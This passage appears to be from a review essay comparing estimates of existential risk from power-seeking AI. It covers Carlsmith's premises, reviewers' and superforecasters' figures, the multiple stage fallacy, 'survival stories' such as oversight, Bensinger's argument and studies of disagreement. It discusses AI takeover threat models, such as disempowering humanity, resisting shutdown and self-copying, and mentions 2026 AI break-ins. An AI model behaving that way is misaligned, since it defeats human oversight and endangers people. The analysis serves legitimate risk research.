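| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
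| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares's overall figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's. A spread this wide supports the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, at least for the last column. Averaging doesn't help much, since the mean of the twelve reviewers' figures is about 17% and the median is under 3%.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued that the mean is misleading when people's uncertainty about each conditional probability covers several orders of magnitude. Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but preferred to show the whole range of possibilities, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That is a fair description of most of the table. But a reader who can't tell which reviewer is right still has to allow for the high estimates. A one in twelve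 chance that Soares is right alone adds more than six percentage points to that reader's estimate.

The reviewers' probabilities for individual premises are more informative than their totals. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the first anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but expected dangerous ones to do enormous damage if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer thought APS systems were very likely and safe ones much harder to build, but expected warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. News of rapid progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the other reviewer's.

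Every reviewer except Thorstad gave premise 2, on incentives, at least 50%. The reviewers disagreed much more about whether safe systems would be much harder to build (premise 3) and whether people would lose control for good (premise 5). Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of those two premises. Replacing Thorstad's figures for them with Carlsmith's would raise it to about 0.7%.

### Two disagreements, premise by premise

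Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet they gave identical figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. So they did not disagree about the incentives to build dangerous systems, about how hard it is to build safe ones, or about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The gap has three sources:

- Carlsmith thought APS systems by 2070 were 2.6 times as likely (65% against 25%).
- He thought permanent disempowerment was twice as likely (40% against 20%).
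- He thought it was 1.9 times as likely that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95% against 50%).

Multiplying 2.6, 2 and 1.9 gives 9.9, which accounts for the whole gap. The first of these disagreements will resolve with time. The third is largely about what makes a future valuable, so evidence about AI training would not be enough to resolve it.

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagreed on all six premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, a ratio of more than 107. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which shows how much each premise contributes to this gap. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 100 is twice as large a gap as a factor of 10.

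| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 77% | 30% | 2.6 | 20% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 34% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 13% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 25% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 6% |

The disagreement on any single premise is at most fivefold. But an average ratio of about 2.2 per premise, multiplied across all the premises, is enough to turn one person's 0.4% into another's 44%. Two people can therefore find each other's totals absurd even if none of the individual answers seems absurd to either of them.

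Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagreed most about alignment. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power. He also doubted Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence hypothesis and the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult. He thought that much of the optimism about the later premises depended on getting suitable warning shots, and that there were many ways this could fail to happen. Someone trying to narrow their disagreement would do best to start with how training affects a system's motives, and would not need to address incentives.

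Some of the differences between reviewers' numbers may come from different interpretations of the premises. Carlsmith warned that his premises were imprecise, so people who gave different numbers might have different things in mind. Several reviewers did ask for clearer definitions. Thorstad wanted more detail on what counts as planning, and both he and Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. The spreadsheet marks the second anonymous reviewer's near-zero figure for premise 6 as a possible misreading of the premise.

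### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers had thought about AI risk before, and many worked on it. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave the same task to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, started the project in 2022. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

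The forecasters first worked alone, and some wrote full reviews. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters joined in there. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for final changes and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
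|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 25% | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Overall estimate | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, about 42% compared with his 21%, but gave the rest a much lower one. They nearly agreed with him on the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which they put at about 10% and he put at 13.5%. But they thought people would almost always recover from one, so their chance of permanent disempowerment was about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how the world would respond after misaligned systems had done great harm.

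The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median answers on the individual premises. Using medians may explain some of this gap, because the median forecaster on one premise is usually not the median forecaster on the next, so the product need not match anyone's opinion. Definitions also affected the answers. One forecaster with AI expertise answered separately for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the results. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two thresholds differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

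Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and he did not know how far to trust their bare numbers on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, which he saw as largely a question of ethics. (With his 95% for that premise, their product would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.)

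He had a good reason to change his estimate. If the superforecasters had given higher numbers than his, he would have become more confident, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they gave lower ones. He compared the result to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another forecasting project, in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed after supposedly arguing the matter out. A participant in that tournament replied that there had been hardly any argument, at least in their group.

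The superforecasters have a good record on near-term politics and economics, which is a reason to take their 5% estimate for disempowerment seriously. But misaligned AI has never done a trillion dollars of damage, so nobody has a record of predicting what happens after it does.

### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Several reviewers thought that splitting the argument into six premises made the final estimate too low. The alleged error is the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a number that is much too low. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

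Carlsmith's report lists three ways that multiplying the premises' probabilities can go wrong. People may fail to properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. And the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false.

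The first problem can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has an even chance of being good or bad at managing AI, and that each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is bad and a 10% chance if it is good. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability of all six is about 27%, because they tend to happen together. Someone who updated after each step would get this right, giving the first step 50%, the second 82% and the later ones about 90% each. Multiplying conditional probabilities is therefore valid, but people may write 50% for the later steps when they should write about 90%.

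In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that Carlsmith had arrived at his 5% by trying to look reasonably uncertain about each step. Someone who does this for *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares thought that once the first one or two steps of a prediction have come true, whatever made them true probably affects the later ones too, so the later probabilities should be extreme.

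Soares first put the premises of Carlsmith's three-premise version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly chose figures for all six premises, they multiplied to about 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he too was making the same mistake.

The other results give this objection some support. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry, put the overall risk at 65%, although the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' direct estimate was also higher than the product of their premise probabilities. In all three cases the gap is in the direction the fallacy would produce, but the same gap would appear if people were counting catastrophes that the premises leave out, as Soares partly was. The six-premise form also doesn't have to produce a low number, since Lifland used it and got 30%.

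Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to be true, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anybody assessing such a claim should break it into parts, because a single overall guess might hide how much it requires. An argument should be divided where it naturally divides. If one underlying fact connects several steps, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, it should be its own premise. Carlsmith accepted that a rapid take-off or a generally incompetent civilisation might connect steps in the AI argument in this way. But he saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

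A forecaster who commented on the report defended its method from experience. He said that people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event, and that good forecasters often split a question into steps to correct for this. However, the longest chain he remembered using had four steps, and the report's has six.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against the fallacy with his three-premise version. He thought three was close to the minimum, since the argument requires that AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also restated the six premises as six ways for things to go well. He gave a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 and, if they can, a 20% chance that the incentives to build them are weak. Together, the six gave a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. He meant this version for readers who feel that a sceptical person should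 give a low probability to any claim.

Soares answered that the reversed version doesn't remove the fallacy, because any one of the six ways is enough to save humanity. Somebody who gives each of them an even chance will put the chance of survival at 63/64, which is the same calculation restated in terms of survival. He wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which *survival* requires several things at once. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The figures were only an illustration, but they look just as modest as Carlsmith's and lead to the opposite conclusion.

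Carlsmith found the example helpful, but pointed out that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 30% chance of survival even when one or more of the conditions failed, its overall chance would roughly double, to 46%. Soares's version is therefore open to the same complaint as Carlsmith's, because each leaves out ways of reaching the outcome it presents as difficult. The estimate depends heavily on which outcome is given the list of requirements.

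Carlsmith thought he gave more weight than Soares to the optimistic possibility on many separate questions, including the ease of alignment, the speed of take-off and the competence of institutions, and that these differences added up. He doubted that form was the main source of their disagreement. The table supports his view, since their estimates differ by 50 percentage points or more on both premise 3 and premise 5.

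Lifland, a forecaster, made a related objection using the board-game idea of a win condition, a position from which a player can be fairly sure of winning. Carlsmith had asked how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe, rather than how likely it is to reach a position where catastrophe is no longer a serious danger. Lifland thought Carlsmith's question leads people to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would take over, so they underestimate how many developers must all avoid deploying a dangerous system. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one failed. High probabilities for premises 4 and 5 may therefore be correct, even though they feel overconfident.

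Carlsmith thought that Lifland's broader question covered too much, because reaching a good future also means avoiding misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that people need to reach a state in which no actor deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Carlsmith's reply seems right. Premise 4 is already about "some deployed APS systems", so Lifland's point does not change the argument, but it is a good reason to check whether one's probability for that premise is high enough.

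### How humanity might survive

Three philosophers later built a whole analysis around the opposite question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that appeared with several replies in 2025, start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of these has to be false, and the paper considers four ways in which that could happen:

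- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Vredenburgh (2025) observed in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that this reverses the usual order of debate, in which people assume humanity will survive and ask the worried side for proof. Here a sceptic has to say which survival story they believe, and each has difficulties. A technical plateau has to hold even though millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous. A ban needs nearly every country to give up an advantage in a race. Alignment has to succeed even though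 AI systems may compete with people for resources and people plan to keep the systems under control.

The objection to oversight is partly that small risks accumulate over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. For example, if oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, it would have about an 86% chance of failing at some point in 2,000 years. People could use AI to make AI safer, but they argue that new abilities would sometimes get ahead of the safeguards, and that developers would keep trading safety for more power.

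The paper estimates the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every story has a 90% chance of success, the risk is 1 in 10,000. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. The paper treats the 90% estimate as too confident. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would succeed if there is no plateau, to keep the risk no higher than 5%.

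This last calculation is useful because it shows how much optimists need to believe. But Soares's complaint still applies to the method. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so the structure is the same as in Carlsmith's reversed version. Someone who is evenly uncertain about each of *n* stories will still arrive at a risk of 1 in 2ⁿ, although shifting the burden of proof may change the numbers people choose.

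The method can also err in the other direction by leaving out ways to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gave the example of many superhuman systems, all with bad goals, that stop one another from taking over. Humanity survives even though nobody oversees the systems in any normal sense. Dung concluded that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because people overlook some of them, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because people overlook some routes to catastrophe. An "everything else" category would not help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. He suggested using both methods. If a person's lower bound came out above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates would have to be wrong.

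In their replies to critics, the three philosophers accepted this in principle and were happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubted that they were overestimating by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising.

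There is more reason to think that Carlsmith's lower bound is well below the total risk from AI, because he deliberately excluded catastrophes in which nobody loses control of the machines. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the risk of catastrophes with and without loss of control separately and finds the probabilities comparable. The two bounds also cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years and does not count a mere loss of political control as destruction. Before applying Dung's test, one would have to use both methods to estimate the risk of the same outcome over the same period.

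### What has changed since 2023

The reviews and the superforecasters' answers record opinions from 2021 to 2023. Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than was typical there, among both leaders and staff. Kokotajlo, by then known for the *AI 2027* scenario, has turned to ways of avoiding the danger. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), recorded that July, he discusses his plan to slow AI development and how the United States and China might agree to it.

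Events since then have affected premise 1 the most. If it were now certain and everyone kept their other figures, Aschenbrenner's total would rise from 0.5% to about 2% and Carlsmith's 2021 estimate from 5% to about 8%, shrinking the gap between them from tenfold to less than fourfold. The first anonymous reviewer's total would barely change. Wallace's would rise from about 2% to about 17%, because almost all of his optimism was about timing.

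Wallace might reasonably want to change his other figures too. He suspected that nobody could build APS systems without coming to understand AI goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would teach AI its goals with anything as crude as training data. By the end of 2026, developers had built very capable agents largely by training them on data and rewarding good results, but still could not reliably tell what goals those agents had. This weakens his reason for giving premise 3 only 30%.

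## Whether critics and defenders now argue about the same claims

Carlsmith's reviewers could see where they disagreed because they all answered the same six questions. Most people who argue about AI risk have never answered them, and many have a different argument in mind. Two years after Carlsmith's report, even a philosopher who had published his own numbered argument about superintelligence asked where he could find the case for catastrophe.

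### Chalmers asks for the argument

In spring 2023, David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers replied that he saw "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them, and later suggested a version of the argument himself. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers wanted an argument in the form analytic philosophers use and Yudkowsky did not give him one.

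Erhardt wrote another premise-by-premise version of the argument, with 16 numbered statements. The first is that a powerful AI will push the world towards whatever scores highest on its utility function, its own measure of value. Erhardt also argues that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, if only because resources are limited and maximising one thing leaves less for others. Developers will use gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score in training. This is an unreliable way to give an AI the right utility function, so they will most likely end up with a hostile one.

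Garfinkel had already objected to reasoning from what most possible goals are like. Erhardt partly answers this objection by making the unreliability of training a separate premise. But he supports that premise only by analogy with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants yet gave them goals other than reproduction. Erhardt also relies throughout on utility functions, which Carlsmith had tried to avoid.

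Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Chalmers in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. The argument has five premises:

1. By default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
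2. By default, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

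It follows that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year.

Bensinger called the structure artificial because he did not think anyone believed the conclusion on the basis of a deductive argument. He wrote that people expected ruin because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and that the evidence that mattered most differed from person to person. He offered the premises so that people could say which ones they wanted to discuss. This limits what a critic can achieve by refuting one premise, since people who believe the conclusion may have other reasons for it.

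The fourth premise combines the first three. Bensinger thought it fairly obvious, but acknowledged that someone might accept three strong defaults and still doubt that they were strong enough together. If each of the first three premises had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 73%. He was willing to define a "strong default" as one strong enough to make premise 4 true, but that definition makes the first three premises harder to establish.

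In his recorded response, Chalmers asked for canonical cases for the premises, especially the first, second and fifth. Bensinger's post supplies dozens of links but no single text for any of these premises. He knew of no good source that fully captured MIRI's reasons for expecting such systems to pursue goals. MIRI had never written a canonical argument that such systems would be very powerful, and he did not think it had a centralised argument for premise 5 either. He posted the premises without waiting for his colleagues to endorse them, and named Carlsmith's report and Grace's outline as alternatives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that December was still titled "What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?"

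No version had become standard, and the choice of version mattered. Carlsmith's premises could all be true if machines took power gradually and left people alive, but Bensinger's third premise requires systems that could kill everybody within a few years. A critic who showed that such systems were impossible would refute Bensinger's argument but leave much of Carlsmith's unaffected. Critics in 2017 had faced the same difficulty with Gray's five propositions and Soares's four claims.

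Numbering the premises helped Bensinger's readers argue with him. One wrote that premise 1 was overstated, because an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to kill them until it could run the world's industry without them. Another rejected part of premise 3, arguing that each increase in intelligence speeds up technology less than the last, because inventors still have to run experiments. Kelly had made a similar argument in 2017, but his readers had to work out for themselves which part of the case for catastrophe it weakened. A third reader asked whether "par-human" meant an average person, a top scientist or all of humanity combined. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates.

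### Philosophers settle on Carlsmith's list

Academic critics have mostly chosen Carlsmith's premises as their target. Thorstad calls them a leading formulation in his 2026 paper and sorts the possible objections by the premise they deny:

- **Premise 1, feasibility.** Landgrebe and Smith (2022), and Thorstad himself in a paper of 2025, raise doubts about whether anyone could build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070.
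- **Premises 3 and 4, alignment and power-seeking.** Thorstad's 2026 paper argues that instrumental convergence does not give these premises the support they need.
- **Premise 5, disempowerment.** Adam Bales, in a forthcoming paper, separates several meanings of "disempowerment" and questions whether the worst kind will happen.
- **Premise 6, catastrophe.** Some philosophers deny that creating happy people makes the world better, which would undermine the claim that losing future generations is a catastrophe. Others have suggested that our descendants might suffer, or that wiser and more numerous beings might replace us.

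This list has no critic for the second premise, on incentives, although Thorstad had doubted it as a reviewer. The writers listed under premise 6 were mostly discussing population ethics, so their work is relevant to Carlsmith's argument but was not a reply to it.

The intelligence explosion now has a more limited role in the case for AI risk. Bales and colleagues' 2024 review presents power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate arguments, with objections to each. A singularity would be one reason to expect machines capable enough to take power, but they give others, such as very large numbers of cooperating copies, or people handing over control voluntarily, as a military might with its drones. They also avoid any unified notion of general intelligence and suggest "supercapability" as a better word. A philosopher who starts with this review will not suppose that refuting the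 intelligence explosion refutes the whole case, as a reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 list might have.

Bensinger and Thorstad agree about what defenders have to prove. Bensinger's post acknowledges that instrumental convergence is not enough for the argument unless it is *catastrophic*, meaning that a wide variety of goals would lead a machine to kill everyone if it had the chance. Thorstad states a similar claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They disagree about whether to accept it. Bensinger thinks most goals that give no weight to human welfare would have this result, because people use resources and might interfere, while Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this of real systems.

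Philosophers have continued to produce other structured arguments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* praised how it divided the case and hoped for more work like it. Another commenter rejected its conclusion and several of its steps, and the author conceded that the notion of disempowerment needed a clearer explanation. Cappelen and colleagues were similarly specific in replying to their critics. When one defended the alignment survival story, they gave reasons to think that AI systems would form goals that conflict with human ones.

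### The critics of 2017 since then

The people who began the dispute show much less sign of this precision. The Decoder's undated article *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports comments by Chollet and Yann LeCun on messages from members of PauseAI, a campaign begun in 2023 to halt AI development. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. He said others had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring an age of abundance. He called both groups eschatological cults, meaning cults about the end of the world.

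Chollet added that the AI of the time still lacked intelligence and generality, which is an objection to premise 1, though he did not present it as one. His other remarks, like much of Cegłowski's talk, are about how believing in the risk affects people. Such harm can be real without being evidence about the risk, since even a correct diagnosis can make a patient stop saving for retirement. LeCun accepted that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, but thought that predictions of doom left most people feeling helpless.

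None of the four critics appears among Carlsmith's named reviewers or in Thorstad's list of objections. If Kelly, Brooks or Cegłowski has gone through Ngo's or Carlsmith's premises and said which are false, that response has had no visible influence on the academic debate. New readers still meet the critics' original essays, which are older than both Ngo's and Carlsmith's statements. Boing Boing, for example, recommended Cegłowski's talk again in 2026.

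### The argument of the 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the case to far more people than any list of premises had. They wrote it for general readers, with parables and a long fictional scenario. Its main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die, because developers grow such systems through training and cannot choose what the systems will end up wanting. This is close to Bensinger's first two premises. The claim applies whether superintelligence arrives after decades of ordinary progress or through an intelligence explosion.

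Some critics nonetheless disputed the intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the book and *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others, both rest on a chain going back to Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He argued that by 2025 nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly answers Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing out that no existing AI architecture had shown that it could improve itself autonomously.

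These criticisms fit *AI 2027* better than the book, because it depicts AI systems speeding up AI research and, as a forecast of particular events, depends on each of its steps. Only the first of El Louadi's three missing phenomena is about an explosion. Strategic awareness is part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, and the difficulty of correcting misalignment is the subject of his third premise. El Louadi was therefore partly arguing about the same claims as Carlsmith, although he attributed them to a different chain.

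His evidence also affects the two defenders differently. A long period without failures would count against Carlsmith's account, but Soares predicted few large warning shots, so this is roughly what he would expect. The break-ins of 2026 have since ended that period.

The critics who aim at speed may be wrong about what the book argues, but they have a point about its confidence. Carlsmith could reach a risk of 5% or 10% without assuming a rapid rise in capability. Someone who says that everyone *will* die also has to rule out that people would notice the problem and correct it in time. Bensinger's post suggests that MIRI's arguments for sudden and rapid gains may be the main reason its staff are more pessimistic than others about how governments will respond. Rapid progress therefore still matters a great deal to the most pessimistic version of the argument, and may explain the book's certainty,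 even though it is missing from Bensinger's five headings.

### What happened when the two sides tried to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents spent weeks working together to understand each other's positions and find out why they disagreed. The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and ran in April and May 2023, about the time of Chalmers's request.

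The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change each side's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

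The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group began the summary of its own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and a commenter on the report noticed that the sceptics left this out when they summarised the same position. Soares had pressed the same point on Carlsmith, and it may be easy to miss in a list of things that must go wrong.

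The groups agreed that AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, to which they gave 90% (sceptics) and 88% (concerned). They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The researchers traced the disagreement about risk partly to four questions:

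- How long will it take AI to go far beyond people in every relevant domain?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will killing every human remain difficult for an advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The first question is closest to Ngo's premise 1 and the second to Carlsmith's premise 3. The other two bear on Carlsmith's premise 5. So these participants were arguing about much the same claims as those in the explicit statements, and they hardly changed their minds.

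One reason is that different evidence mattered to each side. The concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. An answer that reassured or alarmed one group might not change the other's view. One of the best questions for both was whether METR or a similar organisation would find dangerous capabilities, such as an AI that could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected even one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

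The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, the kind Ngo and Carlsmith had written. A commenter defended the concerned group by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that needing a theory does not make long arguments about the future more reliable. Both comments seem right. Explicit premises can help a sceptic see exactly what to doubt, but they give no reason to trust long theoretical arguments.

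Some of the disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Carlsmith's premises stop at 2070, so someone who expects a disaster in 2500 will look like a sceptic on his list.

Most of the forecasting questions will not resolve until 2030. The break-ins of July 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, but they do not settle the question about METR, because breaking into another company's computers is different from surviving independently and resisting shutdown.

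### Where public arguments divide

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), which first appeared in December 2025, studies people who were speaking to the public without a list of premises in front of them. For the pilot, the researchers chose five Lex Fridman podcast guests with very different opinions, including Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, an AI optimist. The September 2026 version covers 463 episodes up to April 2025.

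Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into premises and a conclusion, and a third combined the results. They labelled each premise by type and added any unstated premises the reasoning needed. The researchers found 82 conclusions about existential risk, of which 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and 1,072 contained a real disagreement. The models searched each pair for the earliest premise on which the speakers disagreed.

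| Type of premise | Share of first conflicts | Share expected from how common the type was |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: one thing leads to another | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast: something will happen | 27% | 15% |
| Factual: something is the case | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional: what a word means | 17% | 4% |
| Moral: something is good or bad | 1% | 15% |

The speakers hardly ever disagreed because of values. But about one pair in six first disagreed over a definition, so they were not yet arguing about the same claim. This happened more than four times as often as the number of definitional premises would suggest. Nearly 96% of all the arguments about AI also left at least one premise unstated, and about half of the causal premises were unstated.

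Truong and colleagues give the example of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI. In the models' reconstruction, LeCun rejects predictions of doom partly because they assume that superintelligence will appear suddenly and that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Carlsmith assumes neither. But the models traced the conflict to another claim, that developers can control AI through design, which LeCun accepts and Yampolskiy denies. That disagreement is close to one over Carlsmith's premise 3, although Yampolskiy's "impossible" is a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's "much harder".

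The researchers sorted the causal conflicts into 63 questions and then into 12 themes. They saw a tension in all of them between treating AI as something people design and as something that develops properties its makers did not foresee. They thought research could answer some of the questions, such as what effect regulation has, but could do little to settle others.

The percentages are less reliable than 1,072 pairs might suggest, because the pairs come from only 69 conclusions and one guest's choice of words can affect dozens of pairs. The guests were also not replying to one another, and language models supplied the unstated premises. Still, the study gives a reasonable picture of how prominent people talk about AI risk when nobody asks them for numbered premises, and that picture resembles the 2017 dispute more than Carlsmith's spreadsheet.

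### The old objections and the new premises

Most of the objections from 2016 and 2017 still apply to some part of the explicit statements. In the table, "dropped" means the later argument no longer depends on the disputed claim. "Kept" means the claim remains in other words, so the objection would defeat a premise if it were fully correct. "Probability only" means the objection could be correct and the premise still true, though less likely. Premise numbers are Carlsmith's unless the table names Ngo.

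| Objection | Critic | Status | Where it applies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI need not want to improve itself again and again | Cegłowski | Dropped | Carlsmith's planners need not be able to change themselves |
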